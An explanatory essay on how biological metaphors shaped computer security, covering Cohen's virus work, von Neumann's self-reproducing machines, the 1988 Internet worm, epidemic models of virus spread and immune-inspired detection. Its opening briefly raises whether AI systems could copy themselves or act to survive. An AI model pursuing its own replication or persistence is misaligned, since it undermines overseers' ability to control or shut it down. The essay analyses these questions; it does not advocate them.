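# Biological metaphors in computer security and AI risk: viruses, reproduction and survival

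## What does it mean to call a program a virus, a worm or an organism?

A biological metaphor in computing describes a program as a living thing, which leads people to apply conclusions about the living thing to the program. Novelists and computer scientists began to call certain programs "worms" and "viruses" in the 1970s and early 1980s. Security companies then built businesses around these terms, and computer users began to talk about infected disks and disinfected files. More recently, people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether AI systems could reproduce, evolve or try to survive. The vocabulary matters because it affects how people reason. An engineer who thinks of a program as a disease will look for carriers, quarantines and cures, and a legislator may do the same. Only some of the conclusions they reach this way are true of programs.

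Malware is software written to do harm, whether or not it copies itself. A computer virus is a program that copies itself by inserting its code into other programs. A computer worm also copies itself, but is self-contained and spreads from machine to machine over a network.

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, an enormous list of numbers that training adjusts. The weights are stored in files that a computer can copy like any others. An AI agent is a model combined with software (the scaffold) that gives it tools and memory so it can carry out a task in many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer and reading the results.

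### How the word "virus" carries conclusions with it

Fred Cohen made early use of the biological metaphor in the first formal account of computer viruses, which he wrote as a graduate student at the University of Southern California. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of work from 1984, argued that nobody can fully prevent viruses on a system whose users share programs freely. Cohen then turned to medicine for an alternative: "the biological analogy leads us to the possibility of cure". A doctor has to detect an infection before curing it, so Cohen asked whether a program could detect every virus.

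The comparison with disease led Cohen to ask whether a detector could correctly tell, for every program, whether it is a virus. He proved that none can. Suppose such a detector, D, existed. An attacker could then write a program that runs D on itself, infects nothing if D outputs "virus", and infects other files if D outputs "not a virus". D would be wrong either way. Cohen added that a defender can still write a detector for any one known virus, so the comparison with medicine partly holds.

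Other parts of the comparison are safer because each corresponds to a mechanism in the computer. In Scientific American's *When and how did the metaphor of the computer 'virus' arise?*, Steven White of IBM traces the metaphor to the way a biological virus uses the resources of the cell it attacks to make more of itself. A computer virus likewise depends on a host program and runs when somebody runs the host. It spreads when people exchange programs, roughly as a disease spreads when people meet.

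One weakness of the comparison is that someone writes each computer virus, chooses what it will do, and may release an improved version later. Influenza has no author and its mutations are undirected, so a doctor who treats it has no culprit to look for. The essay *Viruses Are Good for You* says the "one essential difference" between the programs and organic life is that the programs are products of culture. A column in Communications of the ACM (2020) proposed that the counterpart of a microbe might be the programmer and the code together.

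A disease metaphor that leaves out a program's author can change who seems responsible. The cultural historian Jussi Parikka collected examples from the years around 1988. One commentator, Bryan Kocher, called the 1988 Internet worm a "hygiene lesson" and compared keeping a password secret with washing one's hands. Manuals taught "safe hex", modelled on safe sex. Much of this advice was sensible, since backups and caution with unknown software do help, but it moved the burden towards ordinary users. Parikka also found commentators who treated the worm as a human problem and condemned the hacker behind it. His examples show that writers drew conclusions from the comparison with disease, but not that readers accepted those conclusions. Psychologists have since run experiments on whether readers do.

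### What "reproduction" and "survival" run together

Copying, heritable variation and selection usually occur together in living things, but software can easily have copying without the other two. A reader who learns that a program "reproduces" may assume all three. Self-replication means only that a system makes a working copy of itself. Variation is heritable when copies pass their differences on to their own copies. Selection occurs when some variants leave more copies than others because of their traits.

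Two programs that Cohen sketched illustrate the separation. His simple virus looks for a program file whose first line lacks the marker 1234567 and attaches itself to the front of that file. Every copy is the same, so the virus doesn't evolve, however many copies it makes. His "evolutionary" virus puts random statements between its working statements whenever it copies itself. The copies differ and their descendants keep the differences, but the extra statements do nothing useful, so no variant has an obvious advantage. Selection would begin if something in the surroundings treated the variants differently. For example, if a scanner deleted files containing a particular sequence of bytes, copies without that sequence would multiply while the others disappeared. The virus would become harder for the scanner to detect but would gain no new ability.

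"Survival" is also used loosely. In the weakest sense, a thing survives if it merely persists. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, described old viruses this way in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994). He judged that several hundred were well established, and that contaminated machines and archived disks would keep them circulating for years even if nobody wrote another. A system may also act to keep itself running, for example by replacing a part that fails. And selection may have shaped a thing to persist, because traits that kept its ancestors going helped them leave descendants.

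In animals, these senses apply together. A hare runs from a fox because hares that did not run left fewer young. But a programmer can write a routine that restarts a program after a crash, and the routine needs no evolutionary history or wish to go on existing. The fact that a program protects itself is therefore not enough to show that selection produced the behaviour or that anything like a drive causes it.

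### Von Neumann's machine

The theory of self-replication came decades before self-replicating programs. The mathematician John von Neumann outlined it in a lecture in Pasadena in September 1948, which he published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He faced a regress, because a machine that copies itself from plans needs plans of itself. If the plans are part of the machine, complete plans must include plans of the plans, and so on without end.

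Von Neumann escaped by using one set of plans in two ways, as *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains. He imagined the plans on a tape and divided the machine into a building unit A, a copying unit B and a control unit C. Write φ(X) for a tape that describes a machine X:

- A reads φ(X) as instructions and builds X.
- B duplicates φ(X) without interpreting it.
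- C makes A and B do their work in order and puts the copied tape into the new machine.

When the machine is given the tape φ(A+B+C), unit A builds a second A+B+C, which has no tape yet. Unit B then copies the tape and unit C inserts the copy, producing another A+B+C with its own φ(A+B+C). The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine copies it without interpreting it. The original design kept two copies of the instructions, one to act on and one to duplicate, but Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the second copy isn't logically necessary. They also note the close parallel with a cell, which reads its DNA to make proteins and copies the same DNA when it divides.

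Von Neumann wanted more than copying, which he considered trivial because even crystals copy themselves in a sense. Suppose the tape also describes an extra device D. The offspring then has D as well, and every later generation inherits any accidental change to that part of the tape. Selection can act on this heritable variation. Arthur Burks edited and completed his detailed theory after von Neumann's death, and it was published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

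Popular histories and one of the replies in Scientific American trace the computer virus back to von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, but the connection is looser than this suggests. The machine contained its own builder and copier, whereas a virus contains instructions and relies on the computer that runs them to do the rest. A virus is therefore more like the machine's instruction tape than the whole machine.

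### From fictional tapeworms to working programs

The names came from science fiction. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) traces the first published use of "virus" for something that infects computers to stories by David Gerrold, which became the novel *When Harlie Was One* (1972). In the story, a program named VIRUS dials telephone numbers at random until it reaches another computer, then breaks in and leaves a copy of itself. Its inventor plans to sell a cure named VACCINE, but noise on a telephone line causes a mutation in VIRUS, and VACCINE stops working.

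The term "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). Its hero releases a "tapeworm" into a continental computer network, and a character explains that nobody can kill it and that it is "indefinitely self-perpetuating so long as the net exists". If someone disables one segment, the tapeworm fetches a spare from another station and repairs itself.

Engineers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center built a tamer version on a local network of more than 100 Alto computers, many of which stood idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) quotes Brunner at length and then describes a computation that ran in segments, one to a machine. To grow, a segment checked whether another machine was idle and, if it was, sent it a request to restart over the network, followed by the program. The segments kept exchanging status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the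 others treated it as dead and started a replacement on another machine. The worms did not break into machines. An Alto had to accept the request to restart, and the worms contained no code for writing to the disks that users left in their machines.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever somebody restarted one, the worm soon loaded its program into it and crashed it again. They guessed that a copy of the program had been corrupted while moving between machines, so new segments could not start properly and the worm kept searching for more machines. They had prepared an emergency packet that ordered every segment to stop. It worked, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

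If the guess was right, a copying error caused the trouble, but evolution played no part because the altered copies crashed before they could copy anything. Such a mutation would die out among organisms, but here it caused a network outage, which is a reason to take self-replication seriously even without evolution. The episode also helps separate the senses of survival. The worms acted to persist, and the engineers could identify the routine that made them do so. They later added the opposite routine just as easily. It shut down any segment that kept having trouble hearing from the others, on the assumption that the segment itself was the cause.

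### Cohen's definition and his experiments

Cohen got the idea in a class in 1983, when his professor, Leonard Adleman, was talking about a malicious program on a shared computer system at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where Adleman taught, Cohen realised a program that copied itself into other programs would spread like a disease. Adleman suggested calling it a virus. He told WeLiveSecurity (2017) that neither of them knew of any earlier programs of this kind. Some did exist, including Elk Cloner, which had circulated on Apple II computers since 1981, though nobody called it a virus at the time.

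Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a "possibly evolved" copy of itself. The definition does not require harm. One of his examples is a virus that asks the user's permission, compresses a program file to save disk space and attaches itself so that it can unpack the file later. Even a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Spafford objected that such a broad definition includes editors and compilers, and he reported that most people in the field considered "good virus" a contradiction in terms. Almost from the start, then, other people took the word to imply damage, although Cohen had defined it only by how a program spreads.

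Cohen's experiments tested how a virus spreads. He wrote the first virus in eight hours, on a VAX computer running the Unix operating system. He attached it to a new program that displayed Unix structures graphically and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. He had permission, carried out each infection by hand and did no damage. He gained full rights over the system in all five trials, on average in under 30 minutes and once in under five. The infection added less than half a second to a program's running time, and users did not notice. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments.

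In July 1984 Cohen tried a system with much stricter rules, a Univac 1108 that enforced the Bell-LaPadula model, under which information may flow up to more secret levels but not down. After 26 hours of computer time he could demonstrate a virus that crossed from one user to another and climbed to a higher security level. He stressed that it exploited no flaw. It could spread because the rules, which were meant to keep secrets from leaking out, did not stop code from coming in.

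Cohen explained the results without biology. If user A can pass information to B, and B to C, then A's information can reach C. If the recipients can also run what they receive as a program, a virus can spread wherever the information can. To convey the danger, though, he returned to disease, asking readers to imagine an illness that is perfectly infectious, shows no symptoms, and kills everyone infected at the same moment. No known disease behaves like this, but a program can, because its author can set the date on which it acts.

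### The Internet worm of November 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988 a program began to spread across the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities and research centres. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written it, and federal prosecutors later brought him to trial. The program could run only on Sun-3 and VAX computers with versions of Berkeley Unix, but those were common.

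The worm could enter a machine in several ways. A debugging option in the mail program *sendmail* let a remote sender supply commands in place of a recipient's name. The program *finger*, which looks up information about users, accepted more input than it had room for, and the excess could overwrite memory and make the machine run the intruder's instructions. The worm also guessed passwords, partly from a built-in list of 432 words, and used the lists of trusted machines stored on each computer. Once in, it sent 99 lines of code, which the victim machine compiled and ran to fetch the rest of the worm.

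In *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, members of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team that took the program apart, described how it hid. It deleted its own file from the disk while it ran, took the name of a common Unix command interpreter, and about every three minutes started a fresh copy of itself and ended the old one. It did not destroy data or try to. The harm came from a bug. Copies on the same machine were supposed to detect each other and choose at random which would quit, but this check often failed if several copies arrived within seconds of one another or if the machine was slow. Even a copy chosen to quit worked through a long series of password guesses before it stopped. Machines therefore filled with copies and became extremely slow, which revealed the program's presence.

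Many sites reacted to the worm as people do to contagion, by cutting themselves off. Eichin and Rochlis rated full isolation as very effective at stopping the worm, but thought disconnecting had hurt both the sites and the wider community, because the remedies travelled over the same network. A quarantined town, by contrast, can still receive medicine. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning with three steps that would halt the spread. A relay computer on its route was offline for most of the crisis, and the message reached MIT on Saturday morning, after most sites had already removed the worm by Friday evening.

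Accounts of the worm nearly always say it infected 6,000 machines. The figure comes from a television interview on the Thursday night, in which two MIT officials said that the Internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call that rate "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole network, and some wrote that the worm had hit "at least" 6,000 machines. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that nobody made an official count and that other sites did not have MIT's proportion of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet estimated between 1,000 and 3,000. The GAO itself repeated "up to 6,000" in its summary, but the Harvard estimate deserves more weight because it at least rests on asking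 people.

Experts also disagreed about what to call the program. Eichin and Rochlis chose "virus" after working out what might count as its host. They ruled out the network, because the program attacked machines on the network, and they ruled out other programs, because it altered none. They settled on running processes, because the program exploited a process that handled network requests to start a new, viral one. They rejected "worm" partly because biological worms have segments and this program had none.

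Spafford, who had also analysed the program, replied that the argument showed the danger of borrowing terms from another discipline, since a reader might need "an advanced degree in the biological sciences" to follow it. He was a little unfair in claiming that their view made the whole Internet the host, an option they had considered and dropped, but he was right on the main point. He defined a worm as a program that runs independently and sends working copies of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that runs only when its host program does. Anyone can apply that test by looking at the software. The distinction also matters for repairs, because an administrator needs to search for altered programs after a virus and close the holes in the network services after a worm. At MIT, two people spent part of Thursday examining one machine and established by one o'clock that the intruder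 had modified no files. The GAO knew of the distinction but wrote "virus" anyway, "in deference to popular use".

### Is a computer virus alive?

Spafford considered whether a program that copies itself, hides and spreads is alive. He went through nine properties from a list proposed by researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in machines and software.

| Property of living things | Spafford's finding for computer viruses |
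|---|---|
| A pattern in space and time, rather than a particular object | A near match: a virus is a pattern of instructions, though it occupies space only if computer memory counts |
| Self-reproduction | Seems to hold, but the computer does the copying |
| A stored description of itself | The most obvious match: the code is a template, much as DNA is |
| Metabolism | Fails: the computer spends the energy, and would spend as much on a game |
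| Functional interaction with the environment | Holds: viruses inspect and alter memory, disks and system settings |
| Interdependent parts | Holds in part: removing code disables a virus, but a reassembled virus works again |
| Stability when conditions change | Holds: many viruses cope with disk errors and varied machines |
| Ability to evolve | Fails: programmers make the changes |
| Growth | Holds: the number of infected systems roughly doubled each year |

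On self-reproduction, Spafford compared a computer virus to the blueprints of a Xerox machine. Somebody could follow the blueprints, build the machine and use it to copy the blueprints, but nobody would say the blueprints had reproduced themselves. Von Neumann made the same distinction between the tape that holds the instructions and the machine that carries them out. The objection is sound, but a biological virus also relies on a cell to build its copies, and Spafford himself had noted earlier that biologists do not consider viruses alive in the usual sense. His argument is therefore a reason not to call the program an organism, but it does not weaken the comparison with a virus.

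The more important failure of computer viruses as organisms is that they do not evolve on their own. Many viruses existed in several variants, a few in more than a dozen, and some looked like species with distinct behaviour. The DenZuk virus, for example, searched for copies of the Brain virus and overwrote them, which resembles predation. Spafford attributed all of this to programmers, who revised viruses to get past defences or do different damage. Polymorphic viruses, which encrypt each copy with a new random key, did vary without human help, but only in appearance. The nearest thing to an exception was a pair of Macintosh strains that combined into infections unlike either original, though these usually could not copy themselves further.

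These findings describe the viruses of the early 1990s and may not hold for every possible program. Spafford granted that somebody might write a virus able to evolve, but he expected it to be many orders of magnitude larger than the programs it infected and doubted that enough machines could run it. His doubts rest on program size and computing resources, which can change with the technology, whereas the argument about metabolism depends on how one defines the word.

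He concluded that computer viruses are not alive, and that calling them alive would require drastically changing the definition of life. He also saw that if viruses are alive, some of the computers and operating systems around them presumably are too, which is an awkward consequence. Ackley, a researcher in artificial life, was willing to start from that possibility. He asked whether anyone really wants to argue that the growing world of networked computers is *not* artificial life, and proposed treating the link between computation and life as genuine to see what insights followed. Whether viruses count as alive depends on the definition, but where their variation comes from is a matter of fact. In 1994 people wrote the new viruses, so a defender who wanted to anticipate them had to watch those people.

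## What did treating computer viruses as epidemics get right?

Once a virus was spreading, its author had little influence on it. How far it went depended on how often people exchanged disks and programs, and on how soon somebody noticed the infection. Epidemiologists had been calculating with similar quantities for decades. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, of IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, applied epidemiologists' mathematics to computers in *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses*. Stanford University's *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses* calls it the first paper to do so. Kephart and White borrowed much less from medicine than the commentators who urged hygiene after the Internet worm. Their models needed only a rate at which infected machines infect others, a rate at which people clean them, and a pattern of contacts between machines.

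### The equation and its threshold

In the simplest model a machine is either infected or clean, a cleaned machine can catch the virus again, and every machine is equally likely to have contact with every other. The infection then follows

dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − dI

Here I is the infected share of machines, from 0 to 1, t is time in days, and dI/dt is how fast I changes. The infection rate b is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were clean. Some of the others are already infected, so the equation multiplies b by the clean share, 1 − I. The cure rate d is the fraction of infected machines that people find and clean each day. The d in dI/dt is calculus notation, not the cure rate. The IBM researchers called b and d the virus's birth rate and death rate.

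Suppose b = 0.3 and d = 0.1. While the virus is rare, nearly every contact is with a clean machine, so the infected share grows by about 20 per cent a day (0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2) and doubles every three and a half days. Growth slows as clean machines become scarcer, and it stops when b(1 − I) = d, which gives I = 1 − d/b = 1 − 0.1/0.3, or two thirds of all machines. At that point, about 6.7 per cent of machines catch the virus each day (0.3 × 2/3 × 1/3) and the same share lose it (0.1 × 2/3). The infected share plotted against time forms an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve.

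If people clean faster, so that d = 0.35, the early growth rate becomes 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05. The infected share then halves about every two weeks, and the virus dies out. The epidemic threshold is the point where b equals d. Even above it, a virus can die out by chance if people clean the first few infected machines early. *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research* (White, 1998) gives the probability that a single infection starts an epidemic as 1 − d/b, the same expression as for the final infected share. With b = 0.3 and d = 0.1, one introduction in three would die out.

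### Why quick cleaning and reporting mattered

Cohen had proved that no program can detect every virus. The threshold made his result less discouraging, because a defender only has to remove infections faster than they spread to stop an epidemic. Alan Solomon, who made antivirus software in Britain, worked through the same equation in *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses*. He found that raising the probability of detection from 0.01 to 0.5 brought most of the benefit of running a detector, so the software did not have to be particularly good.

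IBM had data to compare with the theory. Kephart and White (1992), in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, followed a large, stable population of PCs in organisations that recorded each incident as it happened. An incident began when a virus entered an organisation from outside, and its size was the number of PCs infected before staff removed it. While the organisations were still introducing antivirus software, training and a central office for reports, the average incident infected 3.4 PCs. In 1991, with these measures in place, the average was 1.6. Incidents of more than five PCs fell from 12 per cent of the total to 2.5 per cent. This drop mattered because those large incidents had accounted for 59 per cent of all infected PCs.

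The comparison had no control group, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Kephart and White tried to check it against a survey by the market research firm Dataquest, which they reinterpreted to give about four infected PCs and diskettes per incident in less protected organisations. Their estimate adds only a little support because it assumed that everyone who answered had misread one of the questions. The better evidence is that viruses kept arriving at the well-run organisations but hardly ever spread within them, as should happen in a population below the threshold.

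Reporting also allowed a defence that the simple equation leaves out. Kephart and White proposed a "kill signal", a warning sent from a machine found to be infected to every machine it exchanges programs with, so that people search for the virus where it is most likely to be. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), they suggested that such checks might explain why so few machines in well-protected businesses had a virus. Hospitals and health departments trace contacts for the same reason, and here the comparison with disease gave IT departments a procedure they could follow.

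### Why most viruses stayed rare

By 1995 IBM had monitored several hundred thousand PCs for six years. *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reported that fewer than 10 per cent of the thousands of viruses written for DOS, the PC operating system of the time, had appeared in a real incident on those machines. Ten viruses caused over two thirds of the incidents. The threshold offers a simple explanation: however alarming its code looks, a virus dies out if people remove it faster than it spreads.

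The epidemic model was most useful when researchers could identify what had changed the rate at which viruses spread or were removed. The Jerusalem virus, which infects program files, was among the most common in 1990 and had almost vanished by 1995. IBM's experiments showed that Microsoft's Windows often could not start on a machine with a file virus. The owner then had to fix the machine, perhaps by reinstalling everything, which removed the virus even if the owner didn't know it was there. Viruses in the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, usually left Windows working and continued to spread. The IBM team therefore predicted in 1994 that boot viruses would keep becoming more common and file viruses less common. Boot viruses accounted for nearly 90 per cent of incidents by the second quarter of 1995, which is good evidence for the team's explanation because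 the prediction came first.

*Biological Aspects of Computer Virology* (Vlachos, Spinellis and Androutsellis-Theotokis, 2009) draws a similar comparison with Ebola, whose severe symptoms and short incubation limit how far it travels, while people with mild influenza move around and spread it. The comparison holds for computers even though the mechanism is different. A program that makes its host unusable prompts a repair, whether the cause is a deliberate attack or, as with Jerusalem, an incompatibility its author did not plan.

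The same facts can fit different explanations of the rates, though. The Brain virus had become very rare by the early 1990s. Solomon attributed this to better detection, because Brain wrote its own name in the label of every infected diskette and users had learned what the label meant. White, Kephart and Chess attributed it to hard disks, because Brain infected only diskettes and people had stopped starting their computers from them. Solomon's explanation raises the removal rate, d, while the other lowers the infection rate, b, and both take the virus below the threshold. Choosing between them requires evidence about users and machines, which the equation doesn't provide.

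White, Kephart and Chess also concluded that antivirus software worked well inside an organisation but did not explain the large changes in which viruses were common worldwide, an awkward finding for a company selling such software. Older programs already detected all the common viruses, so if better software had caused the changes, all of those viruses should have declined, but boot viruses had increased. Changes in disk drives and operating systems explained the pattern better.

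### Failed forecasts and an unsolved puzzle

A rival theory by P. S. Tippett held that every virus would multiply exponentially until about a fifth of all computers had it. Kephart and White tested this sort of extrapolation on their own records. An exponential curve fitted the first three quarters of 1990 very well, with incidents doubling every 4.7 months. The curve implied a ninefold rise between the third quarter of 1990 and the end of 1991, but incidents rose only 2.5-fold.

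The equation with b and d doesn't explain this by itself, since it also predicts exponential growth while a virus is rare. Kephart and White had to drop the assumption that every machine has contact with every other. People mostly swapped disks with colleagues and friends, so a virus soon reached machines that were already infected. In models with local sharing, the number of infections could rise at a roughly steady pace.

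Infections were also hard to count. In early 1992 the news media warned that the Michelangelo virus would wipe the disks of hundreds of thousands or millions of computers on 6 March. IBM had estimated that the virus would wipe about as many disks as would fail that day from ordinary hardware faults. Reports of viruses rose sharply in the two weeks before, but only because so many people were checking, and they found the older Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo. Doctors have the same problem when more testing finds more cases.

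The threshold explained why most viruses failed, but not why the successful ones stayed so rare. These persisted for years, yet at any one time each infected perhaps one computer in a thousand or fewer. In the simple model, an equilibrium of one in a thousand requires d/b = 0.999. If b is 0.3, then d has to be 0.2997. At d = 0.29 the virus would settle at over 3 per cent of machines, and at d = 0.3 it would disappear. Nobody could say why virtually every successful virus should have rates so closely matched, a coincidence that White called "too remarkable to believe". He concluded that something was wrong with the model. Perhaps viruses never reached equilibrium because some change in computing always came first, or perhaps a few heavily infected groups kept reinfecting everyone else.

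### Machines with many connections

In 2001, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani proposed a solution in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. They analysed records of 814 viruses from the trade journal Virus Bulletin, covering February 1996 to March 2000. Most viruses disappeared within two months. The rest declined slowly, with a characteristic lifetime of six to nine months for file viruses and about 14 months for boot viruses and for macro viruses, which infect documents. These lifetimes were long for such rare programs, because antivirus companies usually released a remedy within days or weeks.

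Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani looked for the cause in how computers were connected. They treated each computer as a node and each route for infection as a link. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links falls off as k^−γ, where γ is a constant, usually between 2 and 3. Most nodes have few links, but a small number, called hubs, have a very large number.

Hubs matter twice over. An infection travels along links, so it is more likely to arrive at a machine with many of them, and that machine then has more links along which to pass it on. Let λ be the rate at which an infected machine infects each clean neighbour, divided by the cure rate. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, derive the threshold

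λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per machine and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared number of links. Take 1,000 machines with four links each. The threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. Now give 990 of the machines three links and the other ten 103 links each. The average is still four, but ⟨k²⟩ rises from 16 to 115 and the threshold drops to about 0.035, a seventh of what it was. In a scale-free network with γ between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold sinks towards zero. A virus can then persist however slowly it spreads.

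A virus with a low spreading rate, λ, will persist at a low level, which matches the records. In the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, the infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)) when λ is small, or 7 per cent of machines at λ = 0.1 and about a quarter of 1 per cent at λ = 0.05. Many different viruses could therefore be rare and long-lived without finely tuned spreading rates.

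An organisation that can protect only some of its machines does far better to start with the most connected ones than to choose at random. Random protection misses many of the hubs, and in a very large scale-free network the infection survives unless nearly every machine is immune. In a simulation with λ = 0.25, immunising roughly 16 per cent of the nodes, starting from the largest hubs, was enough to end the epidemic. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared ordinary antivirus use to random immunisation, since it depended on which users bothered to update. An administrator who followed their argument would start with the mail servers and shared file stores.

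It was less certain how far all this applied to real viruses. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani inferred the network without mapping who exchanged files with whom. Their evidence was that all the types of virus survived in a similar way, even though boot viruses travelled mainly on diskettes. Later research on email within one community found a scale-free pattern, which supports the argument in the case of worms that spread by email. Changes in computing may also have cut epidemics short, as White suggested.

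Other researchers questioned whether the threshold really vanishes. Real networks are finite, so even the biggest hub has a limited number of links, which keeps the threshold above zero. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with pointing this out first. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani accepted the point, but calculated that the threshold was still only about a tenth of its value in an evenly connected network when γ was near 2.5 and the number of links per node tailed off somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

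Lloyd also objected, as eWeek's *Under the Microscope* reported, that the 2001 model lets a cured machine catch the same virus again and go on spreading it. That is realistic if somebody deletes the virus and leaves the machine as vulnerable as before, but not if they also close the hole. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010), which Pastor-Satorras wrote with Claudio Castellano, revised the earlier theory and showed that this difference matters. Where reinfection is possible, one large hub can keep an infection going by repeatedly infecting its neighbours and being reinfected by them, and the threshold can fall to zero even in networks that are not scale-free in the sense that mattered in 2001. Where recovery brings immunity, the threshold falls to zero only in scale-free networks. The advice to protect hubs still holds after both corrections.

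### Code Red and Slammer

Some worms are programmed to try addresses at random, so random mixing, the least realistic assumption about office PCs, nearly describes their code. Diskettes and email don't bring machines together at random. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, was one of these worms. In its first version, every copy started its random-number generator from the same value, so all the copies tried the same list of addresses and the worm spread slowly. A corrected version appeared on 19 July. Another such worm, Slammer, attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. David Moore and colleagues at CAIDA, an Internet measurement group in San Diego, worked with other researchers to track both outbreaks from the traffic that the worms sent to unused addresses.

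| | Code Red (corrected version) | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | About 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Doubling time early on | About 37 minutes | About 8.5 seconds |
| Time taken | Under 14 hours | 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes |

Code Red's rise closely followed a logistic curve. Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver dropped the cure rate from the equation, since few owners could react in time, and fitted the resulting curve to hourly counts of the worm's probes at one site. A rough calculation also agrees with the measurements. Going from one infected machine to 359,000 takes between 18 and 19 doublings, or a little over 11 hours at 37 minutes each, and growth slows near the end as uninfected targets run out.

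Slammer followed the curve for about a minute. The entire worm fitted into one small packet of data, and an infected machine could send packets as fast as its connection allowed without waiting for replies. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, a logistic curve starting from one machine would reach 90 per cent of 75,000 machines in under three minutes. Slammer took longer because its copies filled the available network capacity and slowed each other down. The infection rate b, which the model treats as constant, therefore fell as the epidemic grew. This limit had no obvious counterpart in the medical models, because a shortage of air does not usually limit the spread of influenza.

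The Code Red worm had already led researchers to change the equation. In 2002, Cliff Zou, Weibo Gong and Don Towsley published a version in which congestion lowers the infection rate over time and owners patch machines, including some the worm has not reached, which removes them from the vulnerable population. Their model described the later part of the outbreak better than a curve with fixed rates. The added terms came from what was known about routers and administrators and had little to do with biology.

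The assumption of random mixing also stopped holding when Code Red II, a separate worm that appeared in August 2001, tried nearby addresses more often than distant ones. *An epidemiological model of internet worms with hierarchical dispersal and spatial clustering* (2017) explains that this strategy is efficient because vulnerable machines cluster in the space of Internet addresses, so a worm that has found one is likely to find others close by. The modellers measured this clustering and built it into a simulation of the full Internet address space, which has about 4.3 billion addresses.

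Refinements like these are easier to test on malware than on disease, because researchers can record infections automatically and repeat an experiment. According to eWeek, Kephart thought "digital organisms" might be preferable subjects for studying epidemics. Yom-Tov and two co-authors (2019) fitted epidemic models to real malware data in *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*. They similarly suggested using malware to test interventions that doctors might later adapt. Kephart and White had borrowed in the opposite direction, applying epidemiology to computer viruses.

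The speed of the new worms undermined the older advice more than any error in the curve did. Quick cleaning and kill signals had worked against viruses that took months to spread. In *Contagion on the Internet*, the microbiologists Wassenaar and Blaser (2002) credited alerts to administrators with slowing the Nimda worm within hours of its release in September 2001, but they gave no measurements. A warning that took hours would have reached administrators long after Slammer had finished spreading. White, Kephart and Chess had written in 1995 that defences against network viruses would have to respond "probably more quickly than humans can respond". IBM set out to automate the response and called the result a digital immune system.

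If the cure rate in the equation is almost zero, a defender can only slow the spread or reduce the number of machines that a worm can infect. Vlachos and colleagues express the second option with a standard result for epidemics in which recovery brings immunity. An outbreak can grow only if the number of susceptible machines at the start exceeds γ/β, where γ is now the rate at which machines recover or leave the network and β is the rate of infection per pair of machines. When γ is tiny, almost any vulnerable population exceeds this threshold, so defenders have to patch machines before an outbreak starts. Microsoft had released patches about a month before Code Red and six months before Slammer, but hundreds of thousands of machines still lacked them. In 2004 the Witty worm exploited a flaw that had become public only the day before.

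## Where did other biological analogies mislead computer security?

### The immune system

An immune system can attack microbes it has never encountered, without a doctor's help. The antivirus scanners of the early 1990s could only search for signatures, byte sequences taken from viruses that somebody had already analysed, so a new virus could spread unnoticed until an analyst got a copy. Some researchers concluded that a computer could protect itself as a body does, by learning what belongs to it and treating everything else as a threat.

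Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, took the idea from T cells. The body makes these cells with partly random receptors, and many would bind to its own proteins. The thymus destroys those cells before they get out, a process that immunologists call negative selection. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned it into a way of detecting changed files:

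1. Split the data to be protected ("self") into strings of equal length.
2. Generate random strings of that length, throw away any that match a self string, and keep the rest as detectors.
3. Regularly compare the detectors with the data. No detector matched the clean data, so a match means that something has changed.

In their example, the data are eight strings of four bits: 0010, 1000, 1001, 0000, 0100, 0010, 1001 and 0011. The random candidates are 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. Two of these, 1000 and 1001, occur in the data, which leaves 0111 and 0101 as detectors. If a virus changes the last string from 0011 to 0111, the detector 0111 matches it.

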